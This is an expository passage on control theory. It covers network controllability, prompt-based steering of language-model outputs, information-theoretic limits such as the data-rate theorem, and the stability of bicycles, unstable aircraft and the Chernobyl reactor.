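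The calculated paths also took long detours. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 drivers, the path to a target only 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long. A car moving forwards has a milder version of this problem. The state "one centimetre further back, at the same speed" is very close to its present state, but the car can reach it only by braking, reversing and accelerating again. Long detours are a particular problem for linear approximations, which are accurate only near the operating point.

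The failures that Sun and Motter describe concern inputs calculated entirely in advance. Liu and Barabási note that engineers usually prefer feedback, which is much less sensitive to noise. But feedback does not lower the minimum energy, so it does not make up for a badly placed input.

Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested predictions based on a network's wiring. They used systems in which each variable is on or off, and a fixed logical rule determines its next value from the present values of the variables that affect it. In one network of three variables, x₁ affects x₂ and x₃, and x₂ also affects x₃. Methods that use only the wiring predict that switching x₁ on or off is enough to control the whole network. This prediction is correct for only eight of the 64 sets of rules that fit the wiring.

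For example, suppose x₂ copies the previous value of x₁, and x₃ turns on only if x₁ and x₂ were both on. Whenever x₃ turns on, x₁ was on one step earlier, so x₂ turns on as well. So no way of switching x₁ can produce the state in which x₃ is on and x₂ is off. If x₃ instead turns on whenever x₁ and x₂ had different values, the wiring is the same, but switching x₁ at the right moments can produce all eight states.

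Predictions were also poor for a loop of three variables, each of which affects itself. Structural controllability predicts that controlling any one variable is enough to control the loop, but it was not enough under 77% of the 4,096 possible sets of rules.

Gates and Rocha then examined a model of 17 genes and proteins that help form the segments of a fruit-fly embryo. Structural controllability uses the model's wiring to identify several sets of four variables that should each control it fully, but none of them does because full control takes more than four. Three variables are enough to move the model between any two of its attractors, the long-term patterns it settles into. Attractors correspond to cell types or to healthy and diseased states, so biologists usually want to choose between them.

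Another way of using a network's wiring gets better results because, as in the greenhouse example, its goal is less demanding. It aims only to reach attractors. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) describes how to find a set of nodes that together interrupt every feedback loop in a network. Overriding these nodes can steer the network to any of its attractors, even if nobody knows the exact equations, as long as the equations belong to a broad class.

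### Steering language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is far from linear, so Kalman's test does not apply, but researchers can still ask which outputs a prompt can produce. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues studied three older models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short extracts from Wikipedia and placed a prompt of up to ten tokens before each. They called a token reachable if at least one such prompt made it the most likely next token after the extract.

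| Token that the prompt had to produce | How often it was reachable |
|---|---|
| The token that actually comes next in Wikipedia | over 97% (all three models) |
| One of the 75 tokens most likely without the prompt | at least 85% (all three models) |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking, likely or not | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

The true figures may be higher, since a search can miss a prompt that works. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so a token's initial probability is a poor guide to whether a prompt can produce it.

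Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs of an attention layer, the part of a model where the tokens of a text affect one another, are unreachable. Part of the fixed extract's contribution to the layer's output may point away from the target. A prompt of k tokens can cancel at most kγ of this part, where γ depends on the layer and the extract. If the part is larger than kγ, no prompt of that length can produce the target. Longer prompts can cancel more, much as more drivers make a network easier to steer. The proof covers only a single layer, and a language model has many.

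A prompt that makes an unlikely token likely may be a string that no ordinary user would write. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests in a conversation. The inputs are the user's messages, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as its length or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call a value reachable from an opening message if some later request produces it. They call a model controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every opening message.

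Since nobody can try every request, Cheng and colleagues worked out how many to sample. If the property has N possible values, the number of requests m has to be at least N and also satisfy

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The sample then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of including every value that occurs with a probability of at least p. For example, if a string can have ten different lengths and p and δ are both 0.05, 104 requests are enough. Cheng and colleagues repeated the sampling for many openings and kept only the values that the model reached from every opening they tried. They used these values to estimate what the model can reach from at least 90% of possible openings. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it holds only for the kinds of request and opening that the researchers sampled.

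They tested three small language models with up to five rounds of conversation. The table gives the share of the requested values over which each model was controllable when the first request included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story with a given formality | not all | all | all |
| Write a string of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
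| Write a sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Give an even or an odd number | not all | all | not all |

No model was best at every task, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B did best on word length but could not reliably be steered to both even and odd numbers. On the formality task without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five rounds. After each wrong attempt, the user's message gave the requested and actual scores, but the next story often overshot the target in the other direction, as machines with badly adjusted feedback loops do.

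A model that can produce every value may still not produce the one the user asks for, like the miswired lift. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far the result was from the request. For Qwen models given no examples, both controllability and accuracy improved with size, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the more capable models were easier to steer on these tasks. But the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random.

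A model can also follow requests well on average without being controllable, because the average can include a group of opening messages from which the request doesn't work. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but the result depended on the opening message, so it was not controllable on this task.

Models that generate images were harder to steer. When Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. The models were worse at putting an object in a particular corner and tended to put it in the centre. These results depend on the chosen models, requests and measures. They are weak evidence about the leading language models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones tested.

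Controlling a model's behavior also requires more than being able to reach each output. Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to approve refunds within 30 days of a purchase and refuse them after that. For every customer message, there may be one prompt that leads to an approval and another that leads to a refusal. But the shop has to write a single prompt for all the messages before they arrive. With ten kinds of message, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of approvals and refusals, and that prompt has to produce the right one. Similarly, someone with one pipe can bring either of the two tanks to any chosen level, but cannot choose both levels independently.

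Tests of reachability allow a different prompt for each case. Bhargava and colleagues searched for a new prompt for each combination of extract and target token. Cheng and colleagues require a value to be reachable from nearly every opening, but the request that produces it may differ between openings. Cheng and colleagues' measure of accuracy is more informative for the shop, because it compares what the model was asked to do with what it did. The shop would need to keep one set of instructions fixed, vary the customers' messages, and record how often the chatbot makes the right decision, including late in long conversations.

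## How much information control needs

Being able to steer a system to any state is of little use without knowing its current state. The operator who moves a cart one metre along its rail has to know where the cart is and that it is at rest. Theorems from physics and engineering limit how much uncertainty a controller can remove with a given amount of information, and set the minimum rate at which it must receive information to stabilize an unstable system.

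### The uncertainty that feedback can remove

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured a controller's success by how far it lowers the entropy of the controlled system. Low entropy is not enough for control, as the room that stays at 12 °C shows, but a controller has to lower entropy if it is to bring a system from many possible states to a chosen one. Let X be the state before the controller acts, and let C be the sensor reading together with the action it triggers. The theorem is

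ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the controller removes with feedback. ΔH_open is the most it could remove without looking at the state, and I(X;C) is the information it gets by looking. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most 1 bit more entropy than the best open-loop control.

Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states and a controller with two actions, "leave" and "flip". Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails. Without looking, the controller can't reduce this 1 bit of uncertainty, because leaving the coin changes nothing and flipping it only swaps the two possibilities. ΔH_open is therefore zero. If the controller lifts the cup, it gets 1 bit of information and can make the coin show heads every time.

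*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later paper by Touchette and Lloyd (2004), adds a sensor that makes mistakes. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the coin ends up showing tails one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Feedback has removed 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor supplied.

A controller does not always benefit fully from its information. Suppose the coin starts as heads nine times in ten. The same sensor now supplies 0.21 bits, but a controller that acts on every reading still leaves the coin on tails one time in ten, the same as if it did nothing. When the sensor reads "tails", the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the reading gives no reason to prefer either action.

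The 2004 proof has three steps. X′ is the state after the controller has acted.

1. After a reading c, the controller is in the position of an open-loop controller that faces only the states consistent with c. It can remove at most ΔH_open from the uncertainty that remains: H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
2. The same is true on average over all readings: H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
3. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does: H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).

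Together these give H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + H(X) − H(X|C), and the last two terms are I(X;C).

The first step works only if ΔH_open is the best open-loop reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups. Button A moves the ball to cup 1 if it is in cup 2 and otherwise leaves it in place. Button B moves it from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Without information about the ball's position, pressing either button removes half a bit of entropy. A controller that learns whether the ball is in the first two cups or the last two gains only 1 bit of information, but it can then choose the button that ensures the ball ends up in cup 1, which removes 2 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, because once the controller knows which pair the ball is in, pressing the right button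 removes a full bit.

Some actions reduce uncertainty without any measurement. If the controller can also place the coin heads up whichever way it was lying, ΔH_open is 1 bit and the controller does not need to look. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, because they bring several states to the same state. A handbrake, for example, stops a car whatever its speed. The entropy moves into the surroundings, in this case as heat in the brakes. If no action is dissipative, ΔH_open is at most zero, and a controller can remove only as much uncertainty as it has information, as in the entropy form of Ashby's law.

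Dissipation can replace information only if it brings the system to the target state. For example, a handbrake can hold a car at 0 km/h but not at 50 km/h.

The theorem covers a single action. Cao and Feito point out in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) that when a controller acts repeatedly, only information it doesn't already have lowers the entropy further. If the controller has just turned the coin to heads and nothing has disturbed the coin since, a second look provides no new information.

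### Holding a chaotic system in place

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their theorem to the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaotic behaviour:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

If r is 3.7825 and x starts at exactly 0.7356, x stays there. But small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, so x soon jumps around unpredictably. The controller can make small changes to r, but small errors still grow at every setting it uses. ΔH_open is therefore negative, about −0.59 bits, and the sensor has to supply at least 0.59 bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

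In one simulation, the controller adjusted r whenever x was between 0.725 and 0.745. It held x near 0.7356 from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as it stopped. Touchette and Lloyd then simulated about 10,000 trajectories for sensors of different precision. If a sensor can locate x only to within an interval of width w, the theorem implies that the controller can't confine x to an interval narrower than about 1.5w. The simulated controller came close to this limit, but it did noticeably worse when the sensor instead added random noise to its readings.

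### The data-rate theorem

For linear systems there is an exact threshold. An error in a linear system is a sum of components called modes, and in each time step the system multiplies each mode by its own factor λ. Modes with |λ| below 1 die out without help, while those with |λ| above 1 are unstable. According to the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise the system only if the feedback carries

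R > Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum runs over the unstable modes. Wong and Brockett proved an early version in the 1990s, and Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, later proved more general ones.

In *The Many Facets of Information in Networked Estimation and Control*, Franceschetti, Khojasteh and Win explain the one-mode case by tracking the controller's uncertainty. Suppose the controller can locate the error only to within an interval of length L.

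1. In one step, the system stretches this interval to |λ|L.
2. The controller's input can shift the interval towards zero. It cannot shorten it, because it moves every point by the same amount.
3. A message of R bits distinguishes 2^R cases, so at best it tells the controller which of 2^R equal pieces contains the error. The remaining interval has length |λ|L/2^R.

After n steps the length is L(|λ|/2^R)ⁿ. It shrinks if R is greater than log₂|λ| and grows without limit if R is smaller. With several unstable modes, the same argument applies to areas or volumes. The modes' stretching factors multiply, so R must be greater than the sum of their base-2 logarithms.

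Controlling a mode that quadruples in each step therefore takes more than 2 bits per step. Exactly 2 bits would divide the stretched interval into four pieces, each as long as the original, and any disturbance would make the uncertainty grow. Suppose disturbances can shift the error by up to 1 cm either way in each step. If the largest possible error is now E cm and the sensor can send one of M messages per step, the largest possible error after the next step is 4E/M + 1 cm.

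| Messages to choose from | Bits per step | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | grows by 1 cm per step |
| 5 | 2.32 | 5 cm |
| 8 | 3 | 2 cm |
| 16 | 4 | 1.33 cm |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.004 cm |

A few bits above the threshold greatly improve the result, but further bits add little. No amount of information brings the largest error below 1 cm, because the latest disturbance always comes after the latest message.

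Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the smallest number of distinct messages that suffices is the first whole number greater than |λ|. A mode that quadruples needs five messages, and one that grows but less than doubles needs two, or a single bit. The result also holds when random disturbances are occasionally enormous. Most of the time, the controller acts as if the error is within a certain range, but at scheduled times the sensor uses its message to report whether it still is. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and the sensor tests larger and larger ranges until one contains the error.

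Near a balance point, a nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, a 2019 paper, reports that the growth factors of the linear approximation set the minimum information rate needed to hold a system there. In the logistic map, errors very close to the balance point at 0.7356 grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, faster than the average of 1.5. Very tight control therefore takes at least 0.83 bits per step, more than the 0.59 implied by the average.

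### Balancing a pendulum

In continuous time, an unstable mode grows as e^(at), where a is its growth rate. Stabilizing each such mode requires more than a/ln 2 bits of information per second.

An inverted pendulum, such as a broom balanced on a hand, falls over unless something corrects it. If all the weight is at the top of a light rod of length l, a small lean θ obeys θ″ = (g/l)θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The growth rate is √(g/l), or 3.13 per second for a one-metre pendulum, so the lean doubles every (ln 2)/3.13, or 0.22, seconds. Stabilising the pendulum takes more than one bit per doubling, which is about 4.5 bits per second. The pendulum also has a mode that shrinks, which requires no information.

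The mass of the weight cancels out, so a one-tonne pendulum needs the same data rate as a one-kilogram pendulum of the same length. A longer pendulum falls more slowly, so it needs a lower data rate. A four-metre pendulum needs about 2.3 bits per second, while a 25 cm pendulum needs about 9.

Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem on an 18 cm sheet of plywood that two propellers kept upright. The growth rate of its tilt was 7.32 per second, which requires 10.56 bits per second. They balanced it with messages that contained only 8.66 bits per second. The theorem still held because the arrival times of the messages also carried information. The sensor sent a message only when the error in the controller's estimate reached a set size. When they allowed longer delays, the timing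 carried less information and the messages had to contain more.

The required rate thus depends on how fast errors grow, not on the system's strength or number of parts. The controller of a factory with 10,000 machines but only one unstable mode, which doubles every hour, needs just over 1 bit per hour to keep the factory stable. More parts raise the requirement only if they add unstable modes. Balancing a hundred one-metre pendulums that fall independently takes about 450 bits per second.

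If every error dies out without feedback, the threshold is zero. A ball in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom on its own.

The theorem allows inputs of any size, but a real motor has limited torque, so its strength still matters. If a one-tonne, one-metre pendulum leans by 0.1 radians (about 6°), gravity exerts a torque of about 980 newton-metres, and a weaker motor at the pivot cannot bring it back. At 0.01 radians, the torque is only about 98 newton-metres. A controller that detects the lean early can therefore use a weaker motor, but no information will help it bring the pendulum back once the lean is too large for the motor.

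### The price of precision

A stable system may still stray too far from its goal, and the data-rate theorem gives no useful minimum information rate for controlling it. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that a controller maintaining a steady state must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would initially rise if control stopped. Their proof covers noisy and nonlinear systems, whether or not they are stable.

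Suppose a coin on a shaking table turns over once a second on average, and the controller wants it to show heads for a fraction p of the time. The minimum rate is

(2p − 1) log₂(p/(1 − p)) bits per second.

The required information rate is zero for a target of 50%, 0.5 bits per second for 70%, 2.5 for 90% and 6.5 for 99%. Perfect control would require an infinite rate. The controller that needs the least information sometimes turns the coin the wrong way, from heads to tails. If it acted only on tails, its actions would depend more closely on the coin's state, and it would need more information than the target requires.

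For a single linear mode, the bound works out as

(a + D/σ²)/ln 2 bits per unit of time.

Here a is the growth rate of errors (negative if they die out), σ is the standard deviation that the controller maintains, and 2D is the variance that random disturbances add per unit of time. When σ is very large, only a/ln 2 remains, which is the threshold in the data-rate theorem.

Suppose the temperature errors in a room fade at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and random disturbances give the unheated room's temperature a standard deviation of 4 °C. A controller needs no information to keep the standard deviation at 4 °C. To reduce it to 2 °C, the controller needs at least 2.2 bits per hour, and to reduce it to 1 °C, at least 10.8 bits per hour.

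Leighton and colleagues also applied the bound to bacteria that swim towards food. Such bacteria get an estimated 0.01 bits per second from their surroundings. At such low rates, a bacterium that senses only whether conditions are improving does best by reversing direction from time to time, as some marine bacteria do. *E. coli*, which instead turns in a random direction, makes slower progress with the same information.

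The information has to get through the sensor as well as the link to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, proved that the sensor readings must supply new information about the unstable modes at a rate of at least Σ log₂|λ|. A higher rate may still not be enough if the readings leave the wrong kind of uncertainty. For example, a sensor might supply many bits by reporting very precisely how far a pendulum leans, but if it doesn't report the direction, the controller can't determine which way to push. Li and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the threshold. The term is zero for linear sensors with Gaussian noise.

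Even the right kind of information may take extra bits to send as digital messages. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) shows that if a task requires x bits of information per step, any average data rate above x + log(x + 3.4) + 2 is enough.

### What the theorems leave out

These theorems account for the bits that reach the controller but not the time it takes to work out a response. A chess player sees the whole board but may still not find the right move before the clock runs out. If an inverted pendulum's controller needs a second to calculate each push, a small lean grows about 23-fold during that second.

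The simplest version of the data-rate theorem also assumes that the controller knows the system's dynamics exactly. Suppose an error is between 9.5 and 10.5 cm. If it exactly doubles, it will be between 19 and 21 cm, and 1 bit is enough to reduce this 2 cm range to its original width of 1 cm. But if the controller knows only that the growth factor is between 1.9 and 2.1, the error could be anywhere from 18.05 to 22.05 cm, and reducing this 4 cm range to 1 cm takes 2 bits. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how this kind of uncertainty raises the required data rate. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits per step can stabilise a system even when its growth factor is random and has no upper limit.

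Errors in the messages can matter more than their average number suggests. Shannon's link, which gets one symbol in a hundred wrong, can approach its capacity with few mistakes only if the sender encodes data in long blocks, and an unstable system keeps moving while the controller waits for each block. Franceschetti and colleagues explain that if disturbances continue, guaranteeing that the control error stays within fixed limits requires a link that can carry enough information without mistakes. Shannon's link cannot carry any information without risk of a mistake, because any string of symbols could arrive as any other. Keeping the average squared control error within limits is less demanding, but the chance that the controller is still misreading an old message must fall quickly as new symbols arrive.

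An opponent who chooses the disturbances can also make control harder. The interval argument already covers the worst disturbances of up to 1 cm, so an opponent with the same limit cannot defeat a controller that has enough bits. But an opponent can defeat the controller by exceeding the limit, blocking the sensor or altering the messages. The results of Leighton and colleagues assume that disturbances depend only on the system's present state and on chance. On the shaking table, a controller that checks the coin once a second and turns it to heads when necessary will find it undisturbed some of the time. If an opponent instead turns the coin over immediately after each check, the coin will show tails almost all the time. The coin turns over equally often in both cases, but the opponent makes each observation out of date as soon as the controller has used it. The controller could respond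 by checking at times that the opponent cannot predict.

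## Control of vehicles

A person can steer a 40-tonne lorry with one hand. The engine and the power steering supply the force, and the lorry drifts off course slowly enough for the driver to notice and correct it. Some much lighter machines are almost impossible to control, because their errors grow faster than anyone can react or because they first respond in the wrong direction.

### Steering a car

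*Humans can drive cars*, an essay on an internet forum, describes a child in the back seat who cannot understand why the car stays on the road, since adults drop things and bump into furniture, and a small error at motorway speed takes a car off its course within seconds. The child is right about the danger, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and pointing 1° away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by half a metre every second. It typically has a little less than a metre to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane in under two seconds.

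Drivers can control a car because they constantly see the error and correct it while it is small. The steering wheel also makes small corrections easy. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel by 15° turns the front wheels by about 1°. If the driver's hand slips by 1° at 30 metres per second, the car changes direction by only about 0.7° per second and takes about two seconds to leave the lane. If the front wheels turned by the same angle as the steering wheel, the same slip would take the car out of its lane in about half a second.

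The vehicle's response also has to be predictable. On a dry road, a given turn of the wheel produces nearly the same curve every time. On ice, the driver can still see where the car is going, but turning the wheel may not change its direction.

One reader of the essay suggests that people seem only just able to drive because they drive as fast as they can. If they were more skilled, they would drive faster, until they were again close to their limit. This would explain why a couple of drinks, which hardly affect most everyday tasks, make driving much more dangerous.

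### Reaction delay

A driver always responds to the error as it was a moment ago. Suppose the driver reduces the error e at a rate proportional to its size, but with a delay of τ seconds:

e′(t) = −k e(t − τ).

The driver corrects more strongly when k is larger. If k is at most 0.37/τ, where τ is the driver's delay, the error dies out smoothly. If k is larger, the error overshoots, because the driver is still correcting an error that has already gone. Above 1.57/τ, each swing is larger than the last. This limit is about 3.1 per second for a delay of half a second and 1.6 per second for a delay of one second. A driver who reacts more slowly therefore has to correct more gently, and needs a lower speed to have time to do so. Looking ahead makes up for some of the delay.

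Delay is more dangerous when errors grow by themselves. An error that grows exponentially at a rate p is multiplied by e^(pτ) during the delay τ before the response begins. According to *Bicycle Dynamics and Control* (Åström, Klein and Lennartsson, 2005), a human operator can control such a system comfortably if pτ is below 0.2, when errors grow by less than 22% during the delay. Control is impossible if pτ is above 2, when they grow more than sevenfold.

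A rider's delay is estimated at about 0.2 seconds. At that delay, a person can comfortably control a system whose errors grow at up to 1 per second, but cannot control one whose errors grow faster than 10 per second. For a stick with its weight at the top, these limits correspond to lengths of about 10 metres and 10 centimetres. A one-metre stick falls between these lengths, so a person can balance it with effort. This limit applies in addition to the minimum bit rate.

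### Bicycles

A bicycle also falls like an inverted pendulum, and its rider stays up by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is leaning. This moves the wheels back under the rider's weight. In the simplest model that Åström and colleagues use, the lean φ obeys

φ″ = (g/h)φ − (V²/bh)δ − (aV/bh)δ′.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the centre of mass, V is the speed and b is the distance between the wheels. The steering angle δ is positive when it curves the path towards the lean, and a is the horizontal distance from the unsteered wheel to the centre of mass. The first term makes the bicycle fall. The second is the effect of riding in a curve, and the third is the effect of the frame swinging sideways while the steering angle changes. Both push an ordinary bicycle upright.

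A rider can therefore use a simple rule, steering in proportion to the lean (δ = kφ), which works if k is greater than bg/V². With wheels one metre apart, the rider has to steer more than about 0.4° for each degree of lean at 5 metres per second, but more than about 1.6° at half that speed, which is one reason riding slowly is wobbly.

The bicycle partly steers itself. When it leans, the ground's push on the front wheel turns the fork towards the lean. In a more detailed model, Åström and colleagues find that a bicycle with a motionless rider balances itself between about 21 and 37 km/h. Riders benefit most from this self-steering if they hold the handlebars lightly, which frightened beginners find hard.

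If the rear wheel steers instead of the front one, the sign of the third term changes. To curve left, a rider who is leaning left must first swing the back of the bicycle to the right. Because the rider's weight is towards the back, this moves the wheels out from under it and makes the lean worse. The curve starts to correct the lean only later, when the rider may already have fallen. The rule δ = kφ now fails at every speed and for every k, because any steering strong enough to stop the fall also makes the swings grow.

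At one speed, V = a√(g/h), this model fails Kalman's test for controllability, and no steering can stop a fall that has begun. If the centre of mass is one metre high and 0.7 metres behind the front wheel, that speed is about 8 km/h. At nearby speeds the bicycle is controllable in theory, but the required steering is so precise that a person has little chance. *The right way to ride the wrong bike* (Coller, 2025) cites Åström's advice to stay below a quarter of this speed or above four times it, which for this bicycle means below 2 km/h or above 32 km/h.

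In the late 1970s, a US road safety agency paid for a rear-steered motorcycle that was meant to be safer than ordinary ones. It had a low centre of mass and kept steering separate from the front wheel, which does most of the braking. The engineers calculated that its errors would typically grow at a rate p of 4 to 12 per second and advised against building it, but the agency insisted. With a delay τ of 0.2 seconds, pτ would have been between 0.8 and 2.4. The best test riders kept it on two wheels for about 2.5 seconds.

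Richard Klein, an engineering professor, built a rear-steered bicycle from ordinary parts and offered a prize to anyone who could ride it along a set path. Coller reports that hundreds of people failed, including skilled cyclists who borrowed it for a month or more. By autumn 2009 only one person, whom Coller describes as having modest athletic ability, had stayed upright, and that rider could not follow the path. Coller has since shown that the bicycle can be ridden at low speed, where the swing is stronger than the effect of the curve, so the rider can use the swing to balance.

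Other rear-steered bicycles are easier to ride if the rider raises the centre of mass (increasing h) and moves it closer to the front wheel (reducing a). At the University of California, Santa Barbara, several students and one member of staff learned to ride one by leaning forward, standing on the pedals and accelerating hard. If this puts the centre of mass 1.3 metres high and only 0.3 metres behind the front wheel, four times the critical speed is about 12 km/h instead of 32 km/h.

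A bicycle can also be hard to ride because the rider has the wrong habits. Coller describes a front-steered bicycle with a gear that reverses the handlebars, so that turning them left steers right. In theory it is exactly as controllable as a normal bicycle, since the rider only has to turn the handlebars the opposite way. Unlike the rear-steered bicycle, it gives the rider good leverage, but its builder needed eight months of daily practice to learn to use it.

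Even normal bicycles and motorcycles steer in a counterintuitive way. A steady push that would turn the handlebars left moves the machine left for a moment, then makes it lean and turn right. Åström and colleagues say that this has contributed to motorcycle accidents in which a car appears from the right and a novice steers left to avoid it. The correct response is to push briefly towards the car, which tips the motorcycle away from it. Wilbur Wright, who owned a bicycle shop before building aircraft, asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left, and none could explain it correctly at first, although they had all learned to do it.

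Designers can also slow the growth of a machine's errors to suit its operator. Klein and colleagues taught about 600 children, many of them with disabilities, on bicycles with barrel-shaped rollers instead of wheels. If the roller's sideways curve has radius R and the centre of mass is at height h, errors grow at a rate of about √((1 − R/h)g/h). For a centre of mass one metre high, a radius of 90 cm reduces this rate from 3.1 per second to 1 per second, the limit for comfortable control. Such a bicycle turns less nimbly, but instructors can fit rollers with a tighter curve as the child improves.

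### The Bode integral

A controller that is faster than a person can balance shorter sticks and less stable machines, but it also has limits. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found one that applies to every feedback controller. It concerns the sensitivity S, which is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If S is 0.1 for a slow gust of wind, feedback removes nine tenths of the gust's effect, whereas if S is 2, feedback doubles the effect.

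S depends on the frequency of the disturbance, ω. Bode's result, in the form that Stein (2003) gives in *Respect the Unstable*, is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π Σ p, from ω = 0 to ∞.

The sum runs over the growth rates p of the unstable modes. If there are none, the integral is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others, measured in logarithms. If the system is unstable, the deterioration has to exceed the improvement. Gunter Stein, who designed flight controls at Honeywell, compares the engineer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but not get rid of it, and who has more dirt to move when the system is unstable.

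In theory, the engineer could spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it did no harm. Stein points out that real equipment does not allow this. Above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth Ω, motors lag, structures bend and nobody can predict the response accurately. Nearly all the dirt therefore has to fit below Ω. If the engineer spreads it evenly there, the sensitivity is

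S = e^(πp/Ω).

A loop with high sensitivity is also close to instability, so a small mistake in the strength or timing of a correction can make it fail. Stein estimates that a person can respond accurately up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The table shows the results of applying this limit and the 0.2-second delay to sticks with their weight at the top.

| Length of stick | Growth rate p | Growth of an error in 0.2 seconds | Sensitivity S |
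|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.6 per second | × 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 m | 3.1 per second | × 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 per second | × 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 per second | × 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 per second | × 7.2 | 11.9 |

The difficulty rises steeply for sticks shorter than about half a metre, which agrees with most people's experience. Practice can bring a person closer to the limit but does not remove it.

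### The X-29 and the Gripen

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was unstable because the lift acted in front of the centre of gravity, so if the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Its designers made it unstable on purpose because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift, which wastes some lift and adds weight. They wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the lift acts further forward at lower speeds. Errors there grew exponentially at a rate of up to 6 per second, which would have made flying the aircraft by hand like balancing a stick 27 cm long.

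Stein lists the limits on the bandwidth of the aircraft's controls. The sensors were good up to about 120 radians per second, the flow of air up to 100 and the hydraulics up to 70. But the fuselage began to bend at about 40, and the computers, which updated their commands 80 times a second, were accurate only up to 30 or 40. The available bandwidth was therefore about 40 radians per second.

The designers also wanted feedback to reduce disturbances with frequencies of up to 3 radians per second. Digging this ditch adds 3 to the dirt, so

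S = e^((6π + 3)/40),

which is about 1.7. Engineers often express such a result as a phase margin, an angle that measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. US military rules required 45°, and the best that Stein could get was 35°. Even without any ditch, S would have been 1.6 and the margin about 36°.

Several teams had worked on the problem with advanced design software, and they agreed only late in the project that no acceptable controller existed. A calculation of a few lines shows this. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the rule, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein suggests as a rule of thumb that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of errors, but the X-29's was less than seven times that rate.

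The Swedish Gripen fighter was only about half as unstable, but a prototype crashed while landing in February 1989, and another Gripen crashed in August 1993. Stein attributes both crashes to oscillations in which the control surfaces, the movable flaps that steer an aircraft, reached their maximum turning speed. When the surfaces are commanded to move faster than that, they fall behind. The lag acts like extra delay, so the next correction has to be larger, which makes them fall further behind.

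The sensitivity formula does not capture this, because it assumes that the actuators can carry out any command. Real actuators, like the pendulum's motor in the previous section, can bring an unstable system back only from a small enough error. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, the aircraft followed small commands, but once the control surfaces reached their top speed, a slightly larger command made it diverge. Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, redesigned the control software after each crash, the second time successfully. Physical power therefore matters, because the surfaces need enough force and speed to correct the largest error that can build up before they act.

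Even slowly growing errors can become uncontrollable if the actuators are too slow. Stein calculates that in the last seconds before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, its power grew exponentially at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about the same rate as the lean of a falling three-metre stick. The control system was inserting the available rods at their maximum speed, which was too slow to stop the growth.

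### Fly-by-wire

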